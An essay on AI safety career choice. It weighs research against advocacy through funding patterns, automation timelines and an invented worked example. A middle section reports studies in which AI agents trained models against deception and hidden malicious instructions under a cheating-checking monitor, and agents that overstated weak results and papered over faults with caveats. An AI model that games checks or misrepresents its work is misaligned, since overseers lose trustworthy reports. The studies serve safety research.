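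*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, describes four channels through which these ideas spread: online communities, including career advice; forecasts about AI; research papers; and prize competitions. At least three of these mostly reward people who are good at written analysis. 80,000 Hours gives this kind of career advice, so it has helped to create the community whose opinions it now consults. This makes agreement within that community weaker evidence.

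The field also developed partly outside the institutions that might have challenged it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says researchers worried about extreme risks built their own intellectual world, escaping academia's burdens but perhaps losing some of its strengths. 80,000 Hours says AI safety has historically attracted analytical people who drift towards research, and that some enthusiastic newcomers may not realise they have skills for other work.

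Higher pay also encourages people to choose technical research over advocacy. According to one essay on the movement's forum, some employers now offer starting packages worth an estimated $1 million a year, including shares, for technical safety work, while public campaigners earn much less and receive more abuse.

Green-Lowe thinks the grantmakers' own careers explain much of what remains. He read the public profiles of staff at five major AI safety funders and looked for people who had spent years in politics or government and had tried to persuade others to adopt a political position. Counting partial experience as a fraction of a person, he found the equivalent of five political experts and 19 researchers. He suggests that these researchers understand and trust proposals from people like themselves, and that informal advice from outside experts doesn't correct this because staff can ignore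 it without consequences.

The similarity between this ratio and the 3.6 researchers per advocate is weak evidence of bias. Both figures depend on Green-Lowe's own classifications, and he made the second count after several of these funders had refused to support his organisation. Even if both are accurate, the funders may have hired researchers because they had already decided to fund research. Showing bias would require comparing how researchers and political experts judge the same proposals.

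Advocacy also gets less money for legal reasons, which would apply however much political experience grantmakers had. In the United States, donors can't deduct gifts to the type of nonprofit that does the most lobbying, and many foundations and company matching schemes can't give to such groups. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy calculates that these rules make about 38% of American giving unavailable to these nonprofits.

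A preference for research was also reasonable at first. Green-Lowe himself thinks the field was right to concentrate on research a decade ago, when it had few policies to promote and few politicians were listening. The movement then changed its priorities as the evidence changed. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Open Philanthropy quickly increased its grants for policy, and in 2024 80,000 Hours moved governance above technical research. But Open Philanthropy did not hire a governance expert for its grantmaking until April 2025, according to Green-Lowe, and Longview Philanthropy was still advertising for an AI policy expert that June. Habit and background probably made the change slower than it should have been.

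The same doubts apply to the new enthusiasm for advocacy. The leaders who voted for it at the 2026 summit belong to the community that built a field mostly of researchers, and they learned about AI through many of the same forums, papers and friends. If their backgrounds are a reason to distrust the old preference for research, they are also a reason to look for independent evidence before accepting the new preference for advocacy.

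## Whether human research will pay off in time

Someone who decides on a research career in late 2026 has to train for it, find something out and wait for other people to use the result. Meanwhile, AI companies are trying to build systems that can do research themselves. If they succeed soon, many people now entering the field will finish training too late to contribute much, but if they take decades, people who rush in unprepared will achieve less than they could have.

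### Delays and forecasts

Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that some people had moved into work on AI risks within months, often through fellowships lasting three months to two years. A doctorate takes about five years, and most new researchers work under supervision before they lead projects. Other people then have to adopt the findings. Jones and Summers allowed three, six or 20 years for this, depending on the kind of research.

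The table adds up these delays for three people who start in January 2027. The preparation times are rough guesses.

| Starting point | Leads own research | Product development pays off | Applied research pays off | Basic research pays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher changing fields (1 year) | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 | 2048 |
| New doctoral student (6 years) | 2033 | 2036 | 2039 | 2053 |
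| New undergraduate (10 years) | 2037 | 2040 | 2043 | 2057 |

The fast forecast comes mainly from people at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Todd cites Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who sees a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. Todd thinks such systems could then speed up their own improvement and lead to AI that can do almost any computer-based job by about 2030. On that forecast, the experienced researcher gets at most a year of independent work before AI can do AI research, and the other two are still studying at that point.

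In Todd's slowest scenario, current methods stop improving fairly soon and progress stalls for several decades. Even basic research by today's undergraduates could then pay off before AI took over the work. In his middle scenario, the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. The safety leaders surveyed before the 2026 summit gave a similar timeline. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do over 90% of existing jobs was 2033.

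The table is probably too pessimistic about some safety research. Jones and Summers estimated how long research takes to raise productivity across an economy, but a safety method may need only a few companies to adopt it.

### Ord's argument about timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that an hour of work can be worth far more at one time than at another. People are *nearsighted* about the future, so someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may later learn that another danger was worse, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

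Other work is worth more if people do it early. It is better to correct a field's direction before it has spent years going the wrong way, and a person who trains early has longer to use the skills. Ord thought that one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work by recruiting others. Some research also has what he called *serial depth*, meaning that each stage depends on the one before. If there are ten stages and each takes a year, the work takes ten years, however many people join. Ord was least sure how much serial depth mattered.

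He therefore suggested that the best career advice might change over the decades. People would first set direction and build the field, then accumulate flexible resources such as money and influence, and leave most specialist technical work until the danger was closer. He made an exception for early research that showed whether a risk was credible, won academic respect for the subject or kept a movement interested.

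Ord was planning for a long wait. In the survey he used, experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and leading researchers' was 2050. Someone who now expects it in 2033 has about seven years, and can study faults in systems that companies already sell. Ord's reasoning then favours doing the specialist work now. Recruitment also has less time to enlarge the field. At the 21% annual growth that McAleese estimated, a field would grow nearly fourfold in seven years and more than a hundredfold in 25, though no field could keep up that rate for so long.

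If AI develops slowly, much of the original advice still holds. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that nobody can predict at all precisely when advanced AI will arrive, so field-building and foundational research are still worth supporting. Such work may come too late if AI arrives soon, but it often achieves more when there is time for it to develop.

### Agents that improve a score

Recent studies have reached different conclusions about how much research AI can already do, mostly because they tested it on different kinds of task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to retrain small language models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two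 of the three authors have positions at Anthropic.

For each behaviour, agents first surveyed the published research. Five of them then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the result for the others to build on. Another AI system checked their code for cheating.

On each safety test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

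share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that left the score on any one test unimproved therefore scored zero overall.

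The agents reduced all ten behaviours. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and helped in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training hardware, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

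Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep revising theirs. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. Suppose human and AI ideas were equally good on average, with about four human ideas and 150 independent AI ideas for each behaviour. The best idea would come from an agent about 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven contests about 82% of the time. Their seven wins are therefore weak evidence that they have better ideas, but much stronger evidence that they can test many ideas cheaply, which may matter just as much to an employer.

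In another experiment, which is more discouraging for researchers, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But both groups had read the same published research, most of it presumably by people. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on agreeing with users' mistakes, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once. For that behaviour, 98% of the agents' methods used an approach that built on a technique published in 2023. So human research done before automation can stay valuable because AI systems build on it, even if they don't need new advice from the people who wrote it.

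### Agents without a score

Chen's agents always had a number to improve, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and further credits for computing. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

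The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 overall out of 6. The agents proposed ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

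Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the questions, and few people could write a publishable paper on either in six days, so the result doesn't show that agents are worse than a typical human researcher with the same deadline. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same faults, and they plan to try newer models.

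In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that the claim rests on the company's own metrics. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

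OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Staff still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and agents did very little high-level planning. This fits the other two studies. Agents can do much of the engineering and improve results on a known measure, but people still decide what is worth measuring and whether a result is convincing. It is unclear how long that will last, because the typical OpenAI researcher was still making only modest use of agents in January.

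### A plan or a hope

OpenAI hopes an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, so that progress in AI would help control the dangers it creates. At the 2026 summit, leaders of the field disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or little more than building superintelligence and hoping for the best.

The best evidence that it could be a strategy is another experiment by Chen and colleagues. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The experiment roughly matches the strategy, in which a weaker system helps make its successor safe. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the test covered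 only those ten behaviours.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that using AI agents to do alignment research could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about judgements that have no clear test and that people tend to get wrong, such as whether good results in a laboratory mean that a much more capable system will behave well in the world. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

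Combined evidence is also weaker when its sources can fail for the same reason. Suppose a company runs five safety tests, each with a 10% chance of passing a dangerous system. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. If the tests all depend on the same false assumption, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, so thousands of their experiments could add much less reassurance than they seem to.

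Human researchers make such mistakes too. In most sciences, later experiments can expose them, but a company that wrongly concludes its system is safe may discover the error only after releasing it.

Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They studied measurable faults partly because automated work on harder questions could be dangerous, and they say their results may not extend to those questions. They also worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, since some serious faults may appear only when a system works alone for days. Automated research therefore looks workable for reducing faults that people can already measure, but it is still largely unproven as a way to decide whether a far more capable system is safe.

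### What to train for

These results could persuade someone to spend less time learning tasks that AI will soon do. Years spent becoming a slightly faster programmer may well be wasted. But a person who has never run an experiment will struggle to notice when an AI agent has run one badly, so some practice is still worthwhile even in tasks AI can do more cheaply.

Researchers could also concentrate on choosing questions, checking results and supervising agents. Chen's experiment suggests being careful about which choices to specialise in, because human suggestions about how to improve a score didn't help the agents, although people had chosen the ten behaviours and the tests. Kirgis's agents were weakest at deciding what evidence would settle a question.

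Todd argues that the remaining human part of a job often becomes more valuable as AI takes over the rest. If agents did 80% of a researcher's work and took none of the researcher's time, the researcher could complete five times as many projects. At 99%, the researcher could complete 100 times as many, but at 100% the researcher would not be needed. He compares this with cash machines, which roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed. Banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years until customers began banking on their phones. Supervising AI may similarly be a good job for some years but not last a whole career.

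Research is also a hard career to start. People usually learn to judge research by doing the routine parts first, and Todd thinks organisations may hire fewer junior staff as AI agents take over routine office work. AI safety already has too few senior researchers, and hiring fewer juniors could make the shortage worse.

A third group concludes that people should hurry into research while human work still matters. This makes most sense for someone who can produce useful results within about a year, especially since later AI systems may build on those results. A student who drops out to publish weak papers would contribute little that those systems could use.

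### Whether advocacy is safer

Todd recommends that young people suited to office work look for jobs that involve social skills, management or messy problems, because it will be longer before AI can do them. Much advocacy fits this description. An AI agent can draft a briefing more easily than it can win a legislator's trust or hold a coalition together. But none of these studies tested agents on advocacy, so this is an educated guess. Policy jobs that consist mainly of reading and writing reports are probably about as exposed to automation as research is.

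Advocacy also suffers less from nearsightedness. Ord counted political influence and committed advocates among the resources that people can redirect when they learn more about a danger. Californian campaigners reused their coalition in a similar way after the veto, though a law is harder to redirect once it has passed.

Campaigns take time too. California's took 19 months from the first bill to the signed law. Todd says people can get into policy jobs in a couple of months, but he guesses that someone with ten years in government may help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. On the fast forecast, a junior official, much like a new doctoral student, may therefore not have time to gain the experience that would make their work most useful.

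Advocates might be able to change the timetable. Todd thinks a pause of even a year or two would be very helpful once AI started to improve itself, and that companies probably wouldn't stop without political pressure. A successful campaign for a pause would also give slower research more time to pay off.

### Todd's advice by career stage

Some people argue that everyone should act as if the fastest forecast were true, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's work would matter most. In the interview 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Todd replied that this ignores how much people's abilities can grow. A new student can do little by 2029 but might do a great deal by 2035. He suggests planning for a date somewhat later than the fastest forecast. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also recommends considering both how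 likely each scenario is and how much one could achieve in it.

A simple comparison shows why the answer depends on career stage. Let *p* be the chance that AI takes over before a person finishes training. Let *L* be how many times as much their work would be worth in that case, and *G* be how many times training would multiply their output. Starting work now is better if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × (*G* − 1)

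The table shows how high *p* has to be for starting now to win.

| Effect of training on output | Work worth the same if AI comes soon | Worth 3 times as much | Worth 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (a student, perhaps) | 90% | 75% | 47% |
| 3 times | 67% | 40% | 17% |
| 1.5 times (an established professional) | 33% | 14% | 5% |

The formula assumes that people who start now never improve and that training is worthless if AI arrives first. The first assumption makes training look too good, since people also learn on the job, while the second makes it look too bad.

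Todd similarly thinks younger people should mostly prepare for the middle scenario and build career capital. Established people have less to gain from further preparation, so they can concentrate on the fast scenario. They could take a short course, ask people in the field how they might help, apply widely for jobs and fellowships, and complete a project to show employers. Anyone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, perhaps at a start-up or in government. Those who can't change jobs can donate or help build political support.

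He bases his optimism about quick moves on people who managed them, and admits that many of the jobs have many applicants for each place. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) summarises his longer-term strategy as continually moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear. That is easier for a manager or a programmer than for someone halfway through a specialised doctorate, and hard to combine with research that takes ten years on a single problem.

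## Comparing the options for one person

Maya, an invented computer science graduate, has helped to run student campaigns and is choosing between technical AI safety research and advocacy. The numbers in her comparison are invented too. She can't use them to determine which career is better, but she can use them to find which of her guesses the answer depends on, and therefore which are worth checking.

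### A worked comparison

Count a median researcher's contribution over a career as 1. Maya guesses that she has a 5% chance of being ten times as productive as that, a 45% chance of being a median researcher, and a 50% chance of leaving with nothing done. Research is then worth:

(0.05 × 10) + (0.45 × 1) + (0.50 × 0) = 0.95

More than half of this value comes from a success she will probably never have.

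She gives herself a 60% chance of lasting in advocacy. If she lasts, she expects to be a median advocate, who contributes *v* times as much as a median researcher. If she doesn't, she achieves nothing. Advocacy is therefore worth 0.6 × *v*, and is the better option if *v* is above about 1.6.

Suppose instead that her chance of being exceptional is 1%, and the other four percentage points go to the median case. Research is then worth only 0.59, and advocacy is better if *v* is above about 1.0. Reducing the chance from 5% to 1% lowers the threshold by more than a third, but nobody can reliably tell which of the two chances a new graduate has.

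Each row of the table changes the starting guesses in one way.

| Change to the starting guesses | Research is worth | Advocacy is worth | Advocacy wins if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.60 × *v* | 1.6 |
| 1% chance of being an exceptional researcher | 0.59 | 0.60 × *v* | 1.0 |
| Exceptional researchers are 3 times as productive, not 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 × *v* | 1.0 |
| A good second-choice candidate exists for the research post | 0.55 | 0.60 × *v* | 0.9 |
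| Good second-choice candidates exist for both posts | 0.55 | 0.12 × *v* | 4.6 |
| 10% chance that her research does harm | 0.76 | 0.60 × *v* | 1.3 |
| 10% chance that her advocacy does harm | 0.95 | 0.48 × *v* | 2.0 |
| 50% chance that research training takes too long, 10% for advocacy | 0.48 | 0.54 × *v* | 0.9 |
| 5% chance of being ten times as good as a median advocate | 0.95 | 1.05 × *v* | 0.9 |

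The rows on replaceability assume that the second-choice candidate would do 80% of a median person's work, and would leave AI safety if Maya got the post. She then adds only 0.2 as a median researcher, but still adds 9.2 as an exceptional one. Competition for posts therefore removes most of her value if she is median, but little of it if she is exceptional. It affects her choice between research and advocacy if one field has better second-choice candidates than the other. Hiring managers' reports suggest that research does, which favours advocacy.

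The rows on harm assume that harmful work does as much damage as it would otherwise have done good. If the risk is the same in both careers, it cancels out. But failed advocates may also do damage, for example by annoying the officials they meet. If failing at advocacy did half as much harm as a median researcher does good, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 1.9.

Similarly, a delay that affects both careers equally doesn't change the comparison. But a long doctorate could halve the value of research for Maya if AI systems may take over the work before she finishes.

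The last row shows that the starting guesses were biased toward research, because they gave it a chance of spectacular success and gave advocacy none. The best studies of unequal results cover scientists, but advocates' results may be unequal too. Giving Maya the same 5% chance of spectacular success in both careers lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.9.

Her answer depends mostly on her chance of exceptional success in each career, on who would otherwise fill the posts, and on *v*. She can't measure *v*. The staffing counts gave values from 1.2 to 4.8 for governance work, depending on the assumptions, and didn't cover technical research. She can, however, learn more about her own chance of exceptional success in each career.

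### What a short test can tell her

A test helps Maya choose only if some result would change her mind. Suppose she thinks *v* is 2, so advocacy is worth 1.2, and she is leaning towards advocacy. Before deciding, she spends a month on a research project as a test. Suppose half of future exceptional researchers would do outstandingly well on such a project, but only a tenth of everyone else would.

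If Maya does outstandingly well on the project, her chance of being exceptional rises from 5% to 21%. Research is then worth about 2.5, so she should switch. Otherwise the expected value of research falls to about 0.74, and she stays with advocacy. She has only a 12% chance of doing that well, but the project still raises the expected value of her career from 1.20 to 1.35.

If she thought *v* was 1, advocacy would be worth 0.6, less than research would be worth even after a disappointing project. She might still learn something from the month, but it couldn't change her choice.

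Quick tests should come first. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* suggests a series of tests that starts with two to five hours of reading, then a conversation with someone in the field and another with a friend, at about two hours each. Talking to three more people and reading a book or two takes another 20 hours. The next step is a project of one to four weeks, which could consist of applying for jobs. The guide suggests a placement, internship or degree lasting 2 to 24 months only after these steps. Maya could complete every step before the project, for both careers, in less than two working weeks.

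None of these tests will be very accurate, because even employers are bad at predicting who will do well. The guide reports a 2022 reanalysis of research on hiring methods:

| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interviews, which rate everyone on the same traits | 0.42 |
| Samples of the work | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

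Even structured interviews account for only about 18% of the variation in performance, and most of the studies measured it no more than a couple of years later. The charity thinks trusting one's gut is most like an unstructured interview. It advises getting close to the real work and asking people who have recruited for it which traits matter.

It also suggests averaging the opinions of at least five experts. If each expert's opinion correlated at 0.3 with later success, and their errors were independent, the average of five would correlate at 0.58. The improvement is smaller if all five have read the same essay or heard about Maya from the same friend. She also needs to make criticism easy, for example by asking "What would stop you from hiring me?", which is harder to answer with a compliment than "Should I go into research?"

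Her record can replace some of the guesswork. If half of her graduate class goes into academia and she is in the top quarter, the guide suggests that she can expect to be in the top half of academics. This assumes that the weaker half leaves, but good students also leave for money or family reasons, so it may underestimate her chances. According to the guide, how fast she improves compared with people of similar experience is probably a better sign than her current level.

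### Tests that employers have published

In its review of technical safety careers, 80,000 Hours collects a few employers' descriptions of what would get their attention and adds its own estimate for doctoral programmes.

| Goal | Rough test | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Interview as a research engineer at Google DeepMind | Reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, and share the team's interests | None |
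| Interview as a software engineer at Anthropic, according to one hiring manager | Within a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one | None |
| Theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center | Creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and long thought about alignment | 2023 |
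| Place on a top-20 machine learning doctorate | Be first author of a workshop paper and third author of a paper at a major conference | None |

The theoretical test is three years old, so Maya should check whether the organisation is still hiring on that basis. The two engineering tests may now reveal less about her own ability, because AI agents can do the engineering and someone who reproduces a paper with an agent's help may mainly be showing the agent's skill.

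Reproducing a paper can still be a useful test of judgement. Maya could write down which results she expects to hold up, investigate any that don't, and design the experiment that would best explain the difference. Kirgis's agents were weak at this kind of work. The charity advises getting feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on it, and publishing the code or a write-up so that employers can see the work.

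Theoretical research needs a different trial. The charity suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one problem, then a similar amount of time trying to produce new ideas about it. A fellowship takes more time but gives Maya a mentor who can recommend her.

For advocacy, 80,000 Hours describes useful traits and experience but gives no comparable threshold. Maya can volunteer for a campaign in her spare time, phoning voters or knocking on doors. She can also visit a political centre such as Washington for a few days to attend events and arrange short meetings. A year on a legislator's staff is a bigger test, and it is also the experience the charity values most for advocates.

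She should watch her own reactions as well as other people's. Someone who finds it frustrating to adapt a message for people who disagree, or to settle for slow progress, probably wouldn't enjoy advocacy. She could also test her judgement by predicting, before each meeting, what the other person will object to. If her predictions don't improve after 20 meetings, that counts against her, whether or not the campaign succeeds.

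### When to stop

The charity advises people to stop investigating when their best guess no longer changes or the time they set aside runs out, even if they still feel uncertain. The amount of time should depend on how hard the decision is to reverse. Medical school can justify months of investigation, but a job that Maya could leave after a year needs much less.

She also needs a rule for when to leave the career she chooses. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* recommends reviewing a plan every 6 to 24 months, or whenever important information is due. An academic, for example, could promise to reconsider if they haven't published a certain number of papers by a certain date.

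80,000 Hours suggests some broad milestones for a person trying independent research: they regularly produce work, they have made several new points that matter, at least a few people whose judgement they respect have learned something from it, and some of their new contacts could lead to jobs or funding. As a very rough guide, the charity says people who are an excellent fit often reach these milestones within a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week.

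Maya's rule might therefore be to apply for policy jobs if, after 12 months, no experienced researcher outside her own group has used her work or offered to work with her. Writing the rule down in advance helps, because by then she will have friends in the field and a paper that seems nearly finished, which will make it harder to leave.

A bad supervisor or an unsuitable laboratory can also cause a poor year, and the charity suggests trying more than one research job before giving up on research. That could become an excuse to stay forever, so Maya could allow herself one change of workplace and set a new date. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says a PhD is sometimes worth starting but not finishing, so leaving one early needn't mean that starting it was a mistake.

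A failed bill is a poor reason to leave advocacy, since most of the causes may be outside her control. She can judge her fit better by whether officials ask for her help again and whether other groups want her in their next coalition.

### What each path leaves to fall back on

The career guide recommends having three plans: an ideal Plan A, a nearby alternative as Plan B, and a Plan Z that pays the bills if both fail. One of its examples is Megan Cansfield, who studied in China and wanted to advise on international agreements about AI. Her Plan A was to work her way up in the US government, Plan B was consulting on China or other national security work, and Plan Z was a return to corporate investigations. A job as a social media analyst for the US embassy in Beijing got her into policy, and in 2025 she won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The charity chose a success as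 its example, but her plans would have been sensible even if she had needed Plan Z.

If Maya did technical research, she could still move into the policy and finance jobs usually open to quantitative researchers. Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains researchers to compare charities and interventions, says research skills can also be used to measure whether a charity's programme works, advise donors on grants, evaluate charities, and found new ones.

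Advocacy experience can lead to public relations, corporate government affairs, or campaigns on subjects such as consumer protection and animal welfare. Moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse. Government employers also look at applicants' social media, so years of angry posts could rule out some jobs. Technical credentials make an advocate more credible, but an advocate who wants to do technical research would still have to learn the mathematics and programming. Maya already has some of this training, so research leaves her with more options.

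Fallbacks also change the comparison, because she may do valuable work after leaving a career. If that work would be worth 0.4 after research and 0.2 after advocacy, the threshold for *v* rises from 1.6 to 1.8, a smaller change than most of those in the table. Good fallbacks probably help her more by letting her take a risk and still pay her rent.

### Karnofsky's advice to start with aptitudes

Holden Karnofsky, who helped build the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, would advise Maya to worry less about which career does more good. In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, Karnofsky (2021) proposed building an *aptitude*, a kind of skill that is useful in many jobs and causes, such as research, communication, running organisations or working within a bureaucracy. He was writing for people who give great weight to the long-run future, and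 said he had thought about the subject much less than 80,000 Hours had.

He explains the difference in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, using two hypothetical project managers. One is gaining experience to get a particular kind of job at an effective altruist organisation, while the other is trying to find out whether they are good at managing projects. If, twenty years later, those organisations don't need project managers but an AI company has an important, unforeseen job that needs similar skills, the second manager will have spent those years on the more useful question.

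An aptitude is also easier to test than a career plan. After Maya has spent a year in government, her colleagues can tell her whether she is rising quickly or has stalled, even if they have never heard of AI safety. Karnofsky counts enjoyment and stamina as evidence too, because people who can keep going are more likely to become very good at their work.

His main argument is that an outstanding person is worth far more than a merely great one in jobs that aim to do a great deal of good, and that people can rarely predict which cause or path is best well enough to outweigh this. Maya's numbers show how he could be right. Raising *v* from 1 to 2 adds 0.6 to the value of advocacy. With *v* at 1, moving ten percentage points of probability from the median case to the exceptional one adds 0.9. Good evidence that she was much more likely to excel at one career could therefore outweigh a large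 error about *v*.

The comparison is still necessary. Someone who is exceptionally good at making AI systems more powerful might do a lot of harm. Success by an employer's standards may also be a poor guide to doing good, since a laboratory can promote people for papers that nobody uses. And Karnofsky's example takes 20 years, which Maya may not have if AI systems can do most jobs by the early 2030s. His advice works best for someone early in their career who has several plausible options and expects it to be a fairly long time before AI systems reach that point. Someone with ten years' experience in government already knows a lot about their aptitudes, and can pay more attention to what AI safety needs now.

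Maya could combine the two approaches by using the comparison to reject options that seem harmful or far less valuable, then choosing among the rest by testing where she improves fastest. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, which draws loosely on Karnofsky's list, takes 45 to 60 minutes and could help her decide what to test.

### Common mistakes

People often choose research because they admire researchers. 80,000 Hours observes that they picture the professor in a tweed jacket rather than the hours alone with papers, grant applications and administration. Some also rule out government without being able to say what people there do. Maya can describe how her friends would react to the job but not what she would do on an ordinary Tuesday, which is a warning sign. She could ask herself whether she would still want the work if nobody ever knew she had done it.

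Another mistake is to treat one rejection as proof of poor fit. In the earlier example of 60 good applicants for 15 posts, a good applicant has a 75% chance of rejection even if the employer never hires a bad one. If Maya thought she had a 50% chance of being good enough, one rejection should lower her estimate only to 43%. Five rejections would lower it to 19% if the employers decided independently, but they may all have rejected her because of the same badly written CV. She is overreacting if she gives up without knowing how many people applied or at what stage she failed. Rejections from several employers who have seen samples of her work are much stronger evidence of poor fit.

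Some people stay in academia by default. A doctorate leads naturally to a temporary post and then to another, and universities encourage researchers to continue. 80,000 Hours thinks many stay longer than they should. Maya may be staying by default if she can explain why she took her last job but her only reason for taking the next is that it comes next. Applying for one or two jobs outside academia before each new contract would give her something to compare it with.

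Finally, people mistake a community's average need for personal advice. In 80,000 Hours' surveys, for example, organisations often report a shortage of operations staff. A suitable person could help there, but the shortage doesn't show that Maya is suitable. Even if a median advocate is worth two median researchers, someone with a 20% chance of lasting in advocacy should value that path at only 0.4 median researchers, compared with 0.95 for research under the starting guesses. Maya is probably making this mistake if all her reasons for her choice would apply equally well to anyone else who had read the same survey.
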